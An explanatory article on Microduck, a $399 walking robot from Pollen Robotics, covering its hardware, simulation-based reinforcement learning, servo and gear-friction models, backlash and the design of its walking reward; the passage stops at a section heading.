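# Microduck, a small walking robot that learns new skills in simulation

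## What Microduck is and how it learns

Microduck is a two-legged robot, 25 cm tall, whose movements come from neural networks trained in a computer simulation. Pollen Robotics, the robotics team of the AI company Hugging Face, presented it and opened pre-orders on 27 August 2026, at an introductory price of $399 before taxes and shipping. The launch post, *Meet Microduck*, gives a delivery target of before Christmas 2026 for the first buyers in North America, Europe and the UK. The robot is due to come already able to walk, sit, kick a ball and pick things up with its beak, along with the software for training it to do other things.

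Former researchers from Inria, the French national institute for computer science, founded Pollen Robotics in Bordeaux in 2016, and the company joined Hugging Face in April 2025. Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download AI models, and it hosts more than 3 million of them (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). In the same announcement, published a week after the Microduck launch, Huang wrote that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

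### The hardware

Microduck is 14 cm wide, weighs under 800 g and has 15 motors in its legs, neck and head, according to Pollen Robotics' *Press kit*. It has no arms and grips with its articulated beak. It also has a forward-facing camera, microphones and a speaker. Two inertial measurement units, chips that measure rotation and acceleration, track the motion of the body and head. A small depth sensor measures how long light takes to reflect back and produces an 8×8 grid of distances.

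All of this runs on a Rockchip RK3566, a modest processor with a built-in AI accelerator, with 1 GB of memory and 32 GB of storage. A removable 2,600 mAh camera battery powers the robot for around an hour, depending on use. The robot comes with a game controller, so an owner can drive it before writing any code. Pollen sells the roller skates and ball shown in the launch videos separately, in a $39 accessory pack.

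The "800 g to pick up" in Microduck's publicity is the weight of the robot itself. Its beak can lift only about 100 g, according to *Hugging Face's Microduck is a $399 robot that roller skates* (Popa, 2026). Pollen marks several specifications as provisional, including the camera's resolution and field of view and the depth sensor's range. It describes only the software as open source, because the mechanical and electronic designs remain closed.

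### Why a robot for movement

Pollen's previous consumer robot, Reachy Mini, sits on a desk and cannot travel. It moves its head, rotates its body and waves its antennas, according to CNX Software's *Hugging Face’s Reachy Mini is an open-source AI robot for your computer* (2025), and it has a camera, microphones and a speaker for interacting with people. More than 10,000 have reached buyers. According to Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* (2026), its app store held around 200 programs by May 2026, including an office receptionist that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, built in under two hours. Such programs mostly involve conversation and vision, with the robot's body adding gestures.

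While building Reachy Mini, the team kept asking what a small robot would look like if its main job were to move through the world. Microduck is their answer, and they stress that it is not Reachy Mini with legs. Reachy Mini communicates mainly through speech, whereas Microduck makes only odd little noises, in a voice that the software generates once for each robot. Pollen Robotics describes Reachy Mini as a platform for AI that interacts and Microduck as a platform for AI that acts.

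If a receptionist program gives a silly answer, its developer can edit a line and run it again. When a walking program sends a bad command to an ankle, the robot falls, and on a full-sized humanoid that can mean an expensive repair or an injured bystander. Pollen's case for a small robot is that learning to move involves many failed attempts, which cost little and can happen on a bedroom rug when the robot weighs less than a bag of sugar. Delangue told Fried (2026), in *Hugging Face debuts Microduck, an adorable $399 waddling robot*, that the team designed it to be "made to move, ready to fall". The robot can get up by itself from many common falls.

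Fried says the target audience is AI developers, though Pollen clearly hopes to reach classrooms and hobbyists too. Delangue would consider 50,000 robots sold a success. He puts sales of the best-selling robots so far at roughly 20,000.

### Reinforcement learning, with one small example

The team at Pollen used reinforcement learning to teach Microduck to walk, rather than specifying the movement of each joint. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. Its parts are easier to see in a simpler task, where the robot only has to stay on its feet.

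Fifty times a second, the robot's computer collects a list of 61 numbers that describe the robot's situation. This list is called the observation. *Policies*, the notes that accompany the network files in the robot's software, breaks the list down. Three numbers come from the gyroscope and measure how fast the body is turning. Three more give the direction of gravity relative to the body, and so how far it is leaning. Another 42 describe the joints, with three for each of 14 joints. The last 13 carry a command, such as a walking speed or a head position, from the game controller or another program.

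The policy is the neural network that takes in those 61 numbers and outputs an action, which is 14 numbers, one for each joint. The robot has 15 motors, and the policy doesn't control one of them, presumably the motor that closes the beak. The joints move, the body shifts, and a fiftieth of a second later the policy receives a new observation and outputs a new action.

None of the 61 numbers comes from the camera or the depth sensor, so a Microduck walks without seeing the floor ahead. It senses a slope or a shove through its tilt and its joints, only once the disturbance has begun. Pollen also includes a behaviour for following a laser dot, which must rely on separate software that finds the dot in the camera image and turns its position into a command.

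The reward is a score that the designer attaches to each step. For the task of staying up, the rule might be one point for every step at which the body is within 30 degrees of vertical, with the attempt ending when it tips further. A robot that topples after one second has collected 50 points. One that is still standing after ten seconds has 500. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the total for an attempt of T steps is

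R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

and the purpose of training is to find settings of the network for which the average of R, over many attempts, is as high as possible.

The robot, its ground, its task and its reward together make up an environment, which in Microduck's case is simulated. At the start the network's settings are random, so the simulated robot twitches and falls over. The training algorithm adds small random changes to the actions, runs a large number of attempts and compares the results. Suppose the body is tipping forward, and the attempts in which the ankles happen to press the toes down harder last longer than expected. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make pressing the toes down more likely when the body tips forward. After many rounds of such adjustments, the robot can balance without anyone having programmed how it should use its ankles.

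The robot learns only what the reward encourages. Under the rule above, a robot that squats with its feet apart and never moves gets the maximum reward. To teach it to walk with the same procedure, the designer has to reward moving at the commanded speed, and usually has to add penalties for awkward gaits that emerge during training.

The procedure also needs a great deal of experience, which is the main reason for doing it in simulation. One owner, the Hugging Face user neil-jo, trained the walking policy in *microduck-walk* with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel for 4,000 rounds of adjustment, on computers rented through Hugging Face's Jobs service. In each simulated second, 4,096 robots together gather as much experience as one real robot would in 68 minutes, which is longer than a battery charge lasts. Simulated robots also break nothing when they fall. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025),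 a paper on a free framework for training many kinds of robots in simulation, gives the same two reasons, "safety and cheap data".

### From the simulation to the floor and back

To teach Microduck a new skill, a developer starts with its simulated twin, a computer model of the robot's body, joints and motors that moves in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The developer writes a reward for the desired behaviour and runs training on their own machine or a rented one until the twin performs well. They save the resulting policy as a file in ONNX, a standard format for neural networks, copy it to the robot and start it. Quite often the real robot does something that the twin did not, such as dragging a foot or tipping over when it turns. The developer works out what went wrong, corrects the simulation or the reward, trains again and loads the new file.

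Much of the work lies in that return trip. The recipe in *MuJoCo Playground* has four steps: build a simulated environment that matches the world, express the behaviour as a reward, train the policy, and deploy it on the robot. Pollen Robotics' product page, *Microduck*, lists two further steps after deployment, first refining the simulation and then publishing the policy so that other owners can use it.

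Deciding whether to correct the reward or the model takes some judgement. If the twin drags its foot as well, the simulation has reproduced the fault, and the reward is probably too lenient about foot height. If only the real robot drags its foot, the model is more likely to be wrong, perhaps because the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones or the real floor has more grip. A policy can also work in simulation with so little margin that any small difference makes it fail, in which case correcting either the reward or the model may help.

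The finished skills are stored as separate networks. Pollen counts seven trained moves at launch. The software folder described in *Policies* holds nine files, including one for each kicking foot, one for a forward roll, and alpha_walking, the official walking policy. When an owner presses the kick button, the robot's software switches to a kicking network and then back to the previous one.

### Where the learning happens

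Microduck's network and its settings stay the same from day to day, so a robot that trips over the edge of a carpet on Monday will most likely trip again on Tuesday if it meets the carpet at the same angle and speed. Some press coverage has suggested otherwise. Popular Science told readers that Microduck "constantly learns from its mistakes" and improves as it goes, and presented this as the point of the product. A buyer could fairly conclude from this that the robot would be a little more careful after tripping.

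In the published workflow, all training happens on a separate computer. *Policies* describes a background program on the robot that reads a configuration file naming the ONNX file for each role, then loads and runs those files. The program checks that each network takes 61 numbers and returns 14. If a file fails, the program reports the fault and the robot holds its pose. Owners can try their own policy by writing its location into the configuration file and restarting the program. Consistent with training elsewhere, the documentation describes no step in which the robot records its falls and adjusts a network in response.

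The robot also lacks the files it would need to resume its own training. Seeed Studio, an electronics company that publishes a guide to the official policies, explains that an ONNX file holds only the calculation that turns observations into actions. Training also needs other data, such as the critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come, and the running state of the algorithm that adjusts the networks. These are stored in a checkpoint, a separate type of file that stays on the training computer and cannot be rebuilt from the official ONNX files. The software is open, so a determined owner might still write a learning program for the robot, but the product does not include one.

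Popular Science's mistake is understandable, because a robot with a fixed policy still responds to what happens to it. The policy receives a new observation 50 times a second, so a Microduck that someone pushes will shift its weight or take a step to catch itself, depending on the push. It learned these reactions beforehand, in simulation. A robot can also improve from one month to the next if its owner installs a better policy. Installing a policy that someone has shared online takes one command, which apirrone lists next to the download in *basketball_walk*. Pollen plans to deliver its official policies separately from the rest of the robot's software, so that it can send out a retrained gait without a full software release. Such an update may well make the robot walk more steadily, but the robot's own stumbles will not have contributed to the improvement unless someone at Pollen heard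 about them and changed the training.

Later, the same Popular Science article correctly says that users train a "simulated twin" and then transfer the skill to the physical robot. A Pollen spokesperson also told the magazine that every action in the promotional videos is already programmed and will be available when the robot ships. "Programmed" is used loosely here, since the networks learned the actions by trial and error, but they had finished learning before the videos were made. The article is also slightly wrong in describing each Microduck as having its own twin. Pollen publishes one model of the robot for everybody, and it doesn't include a worn gear or a bent foot on a particular owner's robot unless that owner edits the model.

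## How the simulated twin copies the robot's body and motors

The simulated twin starts from a drawing of Microduck that Pollen's engineers made in Onshape, a browser-based computer-aided design program. An export tool converts the drawing into an MJCF file, the text format that MuJoCo reads. For each rigid piece of the robot, the file lists the mass, the centre of mass and the moments of inertia, which measure how hard the piece is to spin about each axis. It also lists the axis and range of each joint between pieces, and the contact shapes, which are simplified outlines that the simulator uses to detect when two things touch. It leaves out most manufacturing details, such as screw threads.

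Most of these numbers are fairly easy to get right. The design program can calculate a part's mass from its volume and material, and a kitchen scale is enough to check the total. The motors are harder because a drawing doesn't show how much torque a servo delivers on a half-empty battery, or how much of that torque is lost in the gears. Someone has to measure both on real servos.

### What the simulator computes at each step

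Microduck's training code builds on mjlab, a free robot-learning framework that runs on MuJoCo Warp, the version of the simulator for graphics processors. According to Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) in *mjlab*, the framework compiles the robot's MJCF file once and copies the result to the graphics processor. The simulated robots share one description of masses, lengths and joint axes, except where training deliberately varies a value. Each robot has its own copy of everything that changes during simulation, such as joint angles and speeds.

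At each time step the simulator solves Newton's second law for the whole chain of connected pieces:

M(q) · q̈ = τ − h(q, q̇) + Gᵀ f

Here q is the list of joint angles together with the position and orientation of the body, q̇ is how fast they are changing, and q̈ is their acceleration, which the simulator calculates. The mass matrix M(q) depends on the pose, because a bent leg is easier to swing than a straight one. The joint torques from the servos, including gear friction, are τ. The term h(q, q̇) combines gravity and the forces caused by motion, such as the outward pull on a swinging leg. The contact forces, mostly from the floor, are f, and the matrix Gᵀ converts them into their effect on each joint.

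The contact forces are hard to calculate because how hard the floor pushes back depends on the robot's acceleration, which is what the equation is meant to find. MuJoCo solves for the forces and accelerations together as an optimisation problem. It treats contacts as slightly soft, so a foot sinks in by a tiny amount instead of stopping instantly. It then multiplies the accelerations by the length of the time step to update the speeds, and uses those speeds to update the positions.

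The simulator's physics steps are much shorter than the 20 milliseconds between the policy's decisions. If each step lasted 5 milliseconds, for example, the simulator would take four steps per action, recalculating the servo torques at each step while the action stayed the same.

The twin comes in more than one version because checking for contacts slows the simulation. The simulator has to check which pairs of shapes might be touching. Four shapes can form 6 pairs, while twenty can form 190, before counting the floor. The simulator repeats these checks at every step for thousands of simulated robots. A robot that is walking properly touches the floor only with its feet, so the walking model has few contact shapes. A robot getting up from its back pushes against the floor with its trunk, head and legs, which would sink through the ground in the walking model. For standing up, Pollen uses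 a model with all the contact shapes, though it runs more slowly.

### Fourteen joints and a beak

The twin has 14 powered joints, five in each leg and four in the neck and head.

| Part | Joint | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Each leg | Hip yaw | turns the leg inward or outward |
| | Hip roll | swings the leg sideways |
| | Hip pitch | swings the leg forward or back |
| | Knee | bends the leg |
| | Ankle | tips the foot up or down |
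| Neck and head | Neck pitch | leans the neck forward or back |
| | Head pitch | nods the head |
| | Head yaw | turns the head left or right |
| | Head roll | tilts the head to one side |

Each ankle has a single joint, so it cannot roll the foot sideways. Microduck therefore has to keep its sideways balance mainly by using its hips and adjusting where it puts its feet.

The beak is the only moving part missing from this list, so the real robot's fifteenth motor must open and close it. None of the official networks controls that motor. When Microduck picks something up, the network lowers the body and brings the head to the ground, and separate software has to close the beak at the right moment.

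The model files also contain hinges without a motor. Some are for the wheels of the roller skates, and others represent the free play in the servos' gears. According to Seeed Studio's *Create a Custom Microduck Motion*, their names begin with "passive" and a developer must not select them as outputs of the policy.

### From a target angle to a torque

A policy outputs target joint angles, measured from a standard standing pose. HannesVonEssen's *microduck-running* specifies this for a running policy trained on the same twin. Each servo tries to turn its joint to the target angle. All 14 joints use the Dynamixel XL330, a small servo made by Robotis, so one good model of this servo works for every joint.

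The simplest way to simulate a servo is as an ideal position controller:

τ = kp (q_target − q) − kd · q̇

For a single joint, τ is the torque, q_target the target angle, q the actual angle and q̇ the joint's speed. The gain kp sets how much torque the controller applies per unit of error in the angle, like the stiffness of a spring, and kd sets how strongly it resists movement, like a damper on a door. With this formula, the simulated motor delivers the calculated torque instantly, at any speed and with no loss in the gears. A policy trained with such motors could easily learn to prevent a fall with a quick ankle movement that no XL330 can produce.

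Microduck's walking recipe uses a more detailed actuator model from BAM (Better Actuator Models), a free library. BAM grew out of *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators*, by Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues at the University of Bordeaux (2024). The model simulates how a command passes through the servo's electronics, then its motor and gears.

The XL330's controller sets a voltage. In BAM the calculation for a servo of this kind is

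d = clip(g · k_P · (q_target − q), −d_max, d_max)

V = d · V_in

where d is the duty cycle, the fraction of the time for which the electronics switch the supply on to the motor, with its sign giving the direction. k_P is the gain stored in the servo's own software, and g converts the result into a duty cycle. The clip function holds d between −d_max and d_max, normally −1 and 1. V_in is the supply voltage and V the average voltage that reaches the motor. The torque of the motor, τ_m, is then

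τ_m = k_t · V / R − k_t² · q̇ / R

where R is the electrical resistance of the motor and k_t its torque constant, the torque it gives per ampere of current. BAM folds the gear ratio into k_t, so τ_m is the torque at the joint before friction.

The last term comes from back-EMF. A spinning motor also acts as a generator, and the voltage it generates opposes the supply. The faster the joint turns, the less voltage remains to drive current through the motor, until at some speed the motor produces no torque.

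As long as the duty cycle stays within its limits, the equations combine into

τ_m = (k_t · g · k_P · V_in / R) · (q_target − q) − (k_t² / R) · q̇

This has the same form as the ideal controller, which is why the ideal version works as well as it does. But the stiffness now depends on the battery voltage. HannesVonEssen's simulated robots had supplies of between 6.5 and 8.2 volts, and for the same error, a stationary servo produces about a fifth less torque at 6.5 volts than at 8.2. The damping comes from the motor itself, so the designer cannot choose it freely. Once the duty cycle reaches its limit, a larger error produces no more torque.

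BAM's documentation gives fitted values of k_t = 1.62 and R = 3.95 ohms for the MX-64, a larger Dynamixel servo. With these values, the servo produces about 3.1 newton-metres at 7.5 volts and full duty cycle when the joint is still. Back-EMF reduces this to 1.7 newton-metres at 2 radians per second, or roughly a third of a turn per second, and to zero at about 4.6 radians per second. For this servo, back-EMF also provides some 57 times as much damping as the fitted viscous friction, so a model that treated all damping as friction would attribute nearly all of it to the wrong cause.

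The servos also affect each other, because they share a battery. For the fall in voltage under load, BAM uses

V_eff = V_in − g_drop · Σ|τᵢ|

where V_eff is the voltage that the servos actually receive, Σ|τᵢ| is the sum of the torques at all the joints, ignoring their direction, and g_drop is the voltage lost per newton-metre. With a g_drop of 0.5, a robot whose joints together produce 2 newton-metres loses a full volt. A knee can therefore become weaker because the hips are working hard. The library can also cap the current, as the software in many servos does to protect the motor, and delay each command by a few physics steps.

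The motor's rotor adds to the inertia of the joint. If the gears turn the rotor N times for each turn of the joint, the rotor's inertia at the joint is multiplied by N². With a ratio of 200 to 1, that is a factor of 40,000, so a rotor weighing a few grams can noticeably slow down a light leg.

### Friction in the gears

The usual formula for friction in a joint has two parts, one that is constant and one that grows with speed:

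τ_f = −K_v · q̇ − sign(q̇) · K_c

τ_f is the friction torque. K_c is the Coulomb friction, which the joint has to overcome before it moves at all, and K_v the viscous friction, which acts like thick oil. The function sign(q̇) is 1 or −1 depending on the direction of movement, and 0 when the joint is still. At a standstill the formula therefore gives no friction at all, although this is when real gears stick most. The friction also jumps suddenly whenever a joint changes direction, which causes trouble in a simulator.

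Duclusaud and colleagues avoid both problems by treating friction as a budget, the largest torque that the gears can put up against movement. BAM's *Theoretical Framework* first calculates the torque that would bring the joint to rest by the next time step:

τ_stop = −(J · q̇ / Δt + τ_m + τ_e)

J is the inertia the servo has to move, including its rotor's, and Δt is the length of the step. τ_e is the external torque, such as that from gravity or the floor. The simulator applies τ_stop as friction, limited to the range from −τ_max to τ_max, where τ_max is the budget.

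Friction can hold a joint still but can never push it backwards. Suppose it can supply at most 0.05 newton-metres of torque, and a raised leg pulls on a stationary joint while the motor is off. If the leg pulls with 0.03 newton-metres, friction supplies exactly 0.03 in the other direction and the leg stays still. If the leg pulls with 0.08, friction supplies its full 0.05 and the remaining 0.03 moves the joint.

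The size of the budget depends on the friction model. BAM has six friction models, M1 to M6, with a growing number of quantities to measure.

| Model | What the budget includes | Friction parameters |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Coulomb and viscous friction | 2 |
| M2 | M1 plus extra friction near standstill (the Stribeck effect) | 5 |
| M3 | M1 plus friction that grows with load | 3 |
| M4 | Both the Stribeck effect and load | 7 |
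| M5 | M4, with separate load terms for the motor side and the outside | 9 |
| M6 | M5 plus a term that grows with the square of the load | 11 |

Microduck's recipe uses M6. In BAM's *Friction Models (M1-M6)*, with the symbols slightly adapted, its budget is

τ_max = K_v |q̇| + K_c + |K_m τ_m − K_e τ_e| + S · (K_cs + |K_ms τ_m − K_es τ_e| + Q)

S = exp(−|q̇ / v_s|^α)

Q = K_eq τ_e² if |τ_m| > |τ_e|, and K_mq τ_m² otherwise

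The first two terms are the viscous and Coulomb friction of M1. The next term depends on load, because gear teeth slide against each other as they turn, and friction grows as they are pressed together harder. They are pressed hardest when the motor torque and the external torque act in opposite directions. The two torques then have opposite signs, so subtracting one from the other adds their magnitudes. K_m sets how much friction the motor torque causes, and K_e sets how much the external torque causes. They can differ because some gearboxes are easier to turn from the motor than from the output.

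Starting a movement takes more torque than keeping it going, because surfaces at rest settle into each other's roughness. The Stribeck factor S accounts for this. It equals 1 when the joint is still and shrinks towards 0 as the joint speeds up. The Stribeck speed v_s sets how fast the joint must turn before the extra friction fades, and α sets the shape of the curve. The bracket after S contains the friction terms that apply mainly near standstill. K_cs is additional constant friction, K_ms and K_es are additional load-dependent friction from the motor side and the outside, and Q is the quadratic part, with constants K_eq and K_mq.

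Friction probably matters more for a learned gait than for an industrial arm. An arm that has to follow a path precisely uses high gains, so even a small error produces enough torque to overcome friction. Policies trained by reinforcement learning usually work with low gains, which keep the joints soft, so friction uses up a larger share of the available torque.

During Microduck's training, BAM calculates the voltage, motor torque, friction budget and clipped friction, in that order, for every joint of every simulated robot at each physics step. It sets MuJoCo's built-in joint friction and damping to zero so that the simulator doesn't count friction twice.

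### What the pendulum measurements found

To find values for these constants, Duclusaud and colleagues mounted one servo at a time on a test bench, with a rigid rod on its shaft and a weight at the end of the rod. Gravity exerts a torque of m · g · l · sin θ on this pendulum, where m is the mass of the weight, g here is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the rod and θ is its angle from the vertical. The external torque is therefore known at every angle, so any difference between the measured movement and what gravity and the motor would produce must come from friction.

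In one experiment, the researchers let the pendulum come to rest with the motor pulling against gravity, then moved it by hand to find the highest and lowest positions at which it would stay put. Between these positions, friction makes up the difference between the motor's torque and the torque from gravity. If friction were constant, the gap between the gravity torques at the two positions would be the same however hard the motor pulled. On the MX-106 and a much larger servo, the eRob80:100, the gap widened as the motor's torque rose, which M1 cannot reproduce.

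The researchers tested four servos for the full comparison. The MX-64 and MX-106 are Dynamixels with ordinary spur gears. The eRob80:50 and eRob80:100 have harmonic drives, compact gearboxes in which a flexible ring meshes with a rigid one. Each servo made four kinds of movement: oscillations that sped up, slow swings with smaller wiggles on top, slow raising and lowering, and a lift followed by a free drop. The researchers varied the weight and the controller's gain, as well as the rod for the Dynamixels, and made around 100 six-second recordings of each servo. A search algorithm then adjusted the constants until the simulated pendulum matched three quarters of the recordings as closely as possible. The researchers used the remaining quarter to test the result.

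| Servo | Gears | Best model on the bench | Error of M1 divided by error of best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MX-64 | Spur | M5 | 2.93 |
| MX-106 | Spur | M5 | 2.02 |
| eRob80:100 | Harmonic drive | M6 | 2.34 |
| eRob80:50 | Harmonic drive | M3, with no clear gain from later models | 1.51 |

The error is the average distance between the simulated and measured positions. The richer models reduce it, but how much depends on the servo.

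A pendulum has only one joint, so the researchers also built two arms with two joints each, one from the Dynamixels and one from the eRobs. They had each arm trace a circle, a square and two kinds of wave at high and low gains, and simulated the same movements in MuJoCo. M6 was the most accurate on the eRob arm. M4 was the most accurate on the Dynamixel arm, with less than half the error of M1 on every path at both gains. M5 had done better on the bench but was no improvement on the Dynamixel arm. The researchers suspect overfitting, meaning that the additional constants had captured quirks of the bench recordings that did not carry over to the arm.

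This makes Microduck's use of M6 a little surprising. The XL330 was not among the four servos, and the quadratic term brought no benefit for its two larger relatives, even on the bench. M6 may still be the right choice. BAM's documentation advises fitting all six models and choosing by the error on held-out recordings, and a small, cheap gearbox may well behave differently from a big one. But the 2024 results support adding load and the Stribeck effect much more strongly than they support M6. A test on a two-joint leg built from XL330s would settle whether M6 suits this servo.

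The researchers' models also leave out temperature, although a servo's friction changes as it warms up. They leave out sideways forces on the shaft, which a pendulum hardly produces but a leg landing on the floor does. Nor do they account for how long two surfaces have been at rest, which can make them stick more firmly. HannesVonEssen lists temperature, the impact of landing and the flexing of the gearbox among the remaining concerns for his running policy.

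### Since 2024

In the paper, Duclusaud and colleagues measured how well a simulation reproduced the movement of a pendulum and two arms. They did not train any policy, and they named humanoid robots as future work. They presented the paper in 2025 at ICRA, a leading robotics conference. The code has since become an installable library that includes constants for the XL330, so Microduck's developers don't need their own test bench. It works with both ordinary MuJoCo and the version for graphics processors. BAM's *Examples* lists two walking-robot projects that use the library. One is Microban, an open-source humanoid 30 cm tall that learns to walk in mjlab. The other, FRASA, trains a humanoid called SigmaBan to stand up.

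Other groups have also adopted more detailed motor models. The mjlab documentation now describes a built-in electric-motor model that takes a voltage as its input, with optional heating and a more elaborate friction law. It covers some of the same effects as BAM, and heating is one of the effects BAM leaves out. Menlo, which also trains legged robots in simulation, credits a richer actuator model with a significant part of its improvement in moving policies to hardware. That model includes friction, rotor inertia, delay and a limit on torque at high speed, so the improvement can't be credited to friction alone.

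Alternatively, a neural network can learn the servo's behaviour from recordings, an option mjlab also offers. Duclusaud and colleagues discuss an earlier network that clearly outperformed an ideal motor model, but they object that its developers never compared it with a well-fitted physical model. BAM is also practical for a robot like Microduck because a developer can account for a change in battery voltage by adjusting only V_in, whereas a learned model may need new recordings.

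### Slack between the gear teeth

Friction makes a joint harder to move, while backlash leaves it loose over a very small range. Gear teeth need a little space between them or they would jam, so if you hold a servo's motor still and wiggle its output shaft, the shaft moves slightly before the teeth meet. None of BAM's friction terms covers backlash.

Pollen models the play in a joint by adding a second hinge in series with the powered one. The servo turns the first hinge, and the rest of the limb is attached to the second, which has no motor and can swing only 1° either way. When a load pushes the limb to one side, the second hinge rests against its stop and the joint behaves normally. When the load reverses, the limb swings freely until the hinge reaches the other stop. This happens constantly during walking, because each leg alternates between carrying the robot's weight and hanging from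 the hip.

A degree sounds negligible, but the length of the leg magnifies it. Microduck's leg is about 12 cm long. If the hip moves by 1°, the foot moves by

120 mm × 1° × π / 180° ≈ 2.1 mm

and between one stop and the other by about 4 mm. The other joints add their own share. With the leg straight and the knee halfway down, 1° of slack at the knee moves the foot by another millimetre. On a robot 25 cm tall, whose feet need not rise far in an ordinary step, a few millimetres can decide whether a toe clears the floor or catches on it.

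The simulated position sensor has to include this slack. A servo like the XL330 measures the angle of its output shaft, on the far side of the gears from the motor, so on the real robot the reading changes when the limb swings through the gap. The twin reproduces this by adding the angles of the two hinges:

q_measured = q_powered + q_slack

The policy observes the sum of the powered and slack hinges' angles, with no separate entry for the slack hinge. If the simulated sensor reported only the powered hinge, the foot could move several millimetres while the readings stayed steady, and the policy would train on readings that the real robot never produces. The servo's own controller uses the same combined measurement. When the limb slips, the controller turns the motor to correct the error, but the motor can't push the limb until the gear teeth meet again, and the joint can start to tremble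 around its target.

Giving every servo such a hinge would raise the number of joints in the twin from 14 to 28, which slows the simulation, so developers don't always train with backlash. Seeed Studio suggests adding it in the last stage of training, once the robot can already perform the movement. HannesVonEssen trained his running policy without backlash, then tested it both ways in runs of ten simulated seconds. Without backlash, 4 of 512 robots fell. With it, 3 of 256 fell, a difference small enough to be chance, and the average speed was about 1% lower. Backlash also made little difference to the number of falls when he added random pushes and shifted the robots' centres of mass. These tests covered one fast gait on flat simulated ground, where the legs are under heavy load for much of the time. Backlash could well matter more in a slow movement near the point of balance, where the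 load on the joints repeatedly changes direction.

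## How the twin learns to walk

Seeed Studio's *Train and Run Official Microduck Motions* lists eight training tasks for the robot. The first, Mjlab-Velocity-Flat-MicroDuck, is walking on flat ground at a commanded speed without falling. The developer decides what the network receives, what its outputs mean and how to score the result, and the learning algorithm has to find the gait.

### 61 numbers in, 14 numbers out

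Every Microduck policy uses the same observation, whatever the skill.

| Count | Content |
|---|---|
| 3 | Turning rate of the body about three axes, from the gyroscope |
| 3 | Direction of gravity relative to the body |
| 14 | Joint angles |
| 14 | Joint speeds |
| 14 | The previous action |
| 3 | Motion command: forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate |
| 4 | Head pose command |
| 6 | Body pose command |

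The first 48 numbers describe the robot's own state and the last 13 are commands. *Policies* gives the joint data only as a block of 42 numbers. The split into angles, speeds and previous action follows the standard walking task in mjlab, as Zakka and colleagues describe it. HannesVonEssen's recipe fits this split, since it adds an error to the joint angles and a delay to the joint speeds.

The three gravity numbers form an arrow of length one. They are (0, 0, −1) when the body is level and about (0.17, 0, −0.98) when the robot leans forward by 10°. Turning on the spot doesn't change them, so they indicate which way is down but not which way the robot is facing.

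It also has no measurement of the force on each foot. The previous action partly makes up for this, because a servo pushing against a load lags behind its target. If the policy set a target knee angle of 0.50 radians and the sensor reads 0.42, the leg is probably carrying weight or still moving, and the joint's speed helps distinguish the two.

Speed over the ground is also missing from the policy's inputs, even though the task is to match a speed. The simulator uses the twin's exact speed only to calculate the reward. The policy has to learn which rhythm of joint movements produces 0.3 metres per second, and the robot's speed will be wrong on a floor where the feet slide more than they did in training.

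The four head numbers match the four joints in the neck and head. The six body numbers presumably set the trunk's position and orientation, and the official standing policy uses them. An earlier prototype had only the three motion commands, so its policies took 51 numbers as input. Adding the pose commands gave all the skills one input format, and a policy receives zeros for any command it doesn't need.

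The outputs are simpler. For joint i,

target angle = home angle + aᵢ

where the home angle belongs to the standard standing pose and aᵢ is the policy's output for that joint. HannesVonEssen gives the scale of the outputs as 1.0, so they are angles in radians. An output of 0.2 for a knee asks the servo to hold the knee about 11° from its home angle. Fourteen zeros make the robot stand still in its home pose, which gives training a sensible place to start. The policy sends new targets every 20 milliseconds.

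The networks that do this are small. The nine official files total about 6 MB, so if each setting takes four bytes, a network has roughly 170,000 settings, which training adjusts.

### The reward for one step

In mjlab, a developer writes the reward as a list of small functions, each measuring one aspect of the robot's behaviour. The framework multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up:

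r = Δt · (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the measurements and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. Δt is the time between the policy's decisions, 0.02 seconds for Microduck. Multiplying by Δt keeps the total for ten seconds of walking about the same if the developer changes the control rate.

The standard mjlab task rewards the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. It penalizes rocking the body, excessive angular momentum, pushing joints to their limits, changing the action abruptly and letting a foot slip on the ground. Microduck's version also scores posture, and Seeed Studio mentions terms for staying upright and for collisions between parts of the body.

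The speed terms usually have the form

f = exp(−e² / σ²)

where e is the difference between the commanded and the actual speed, and σ is the tolerance. A perfect match gives 1. An error equal to σ gives 0.37, and a much larger error gives almost nothing. An untrained robot that shuffles forward a little therefore scores slightly more than one that doesn't move, and the algorithm can build on that.

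Microduck's real weights are in the configuration file microduck_velocity_env_cfg.py. The example below uses round numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 0.30 metres per second. At this step the robot is moving forward at 0.22 metres per second, drifting sideways at 0.03 metres per second and turning at 0.20 radians per second.

| Term | Calculation | Value | Weight | Contribution |
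|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching speed | exp(−(0.08² + 0.03²) / 0.2²) | 0.833 | 3 | 2.500 |
| Matching turning rate | exp(−0.20² / 0.5²) | 0.852 | 2 | 1.704 |
| Staying upright | exp(−0.10² / 0.3²) | 0.895 | 1 | 0.895 |
| Posture near home pose | exp(−0.15² / 0.3²) | 0.779 | 1 | 0.779 |
| Abrupt actions | 14 joints × 0.15² | 0.315 | −0.5 | −0.158 |
| Rocking of the body | 0.6² + 0.8² | 1.000 | −0.05 | −0.050 |
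| Foot slip | 0.1² | 0.010 | −2 | −0.020 |
| Joint limits, collisions | none at this step | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5.650, and multiplying by 0.02 gives a reward of 0.113 for the step.

Real training runs produce rewards of a similar size. *MicroDuck RL*, a walking policy from the Duck Together project, finished training with an average total reward of 81.5 over attempts averaging 919.9 steps, or about 0.089 per step. Hugging Face user arabellako22 measured 0.148 per step when testing the policy in *Microduck flat-walking PPO*. With mjlab's usual scaling, that corresponds to a weighted sum of 7.4. The positive weights in the table add up to only 7, so Microduck's own must add up to somewhat more.

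None of these terms requires the robot to alternate its feet, or even to lift them. It learns to step because a robot that drags its feet loses points for slipping and probably can't keep up with the command. Zakka and colleagues found that a similar list produced a natural-looking running gait on the Unitree G1, a much larger humanoid, in simulation and on the real robot.

### Rewards that teach the wrong thing

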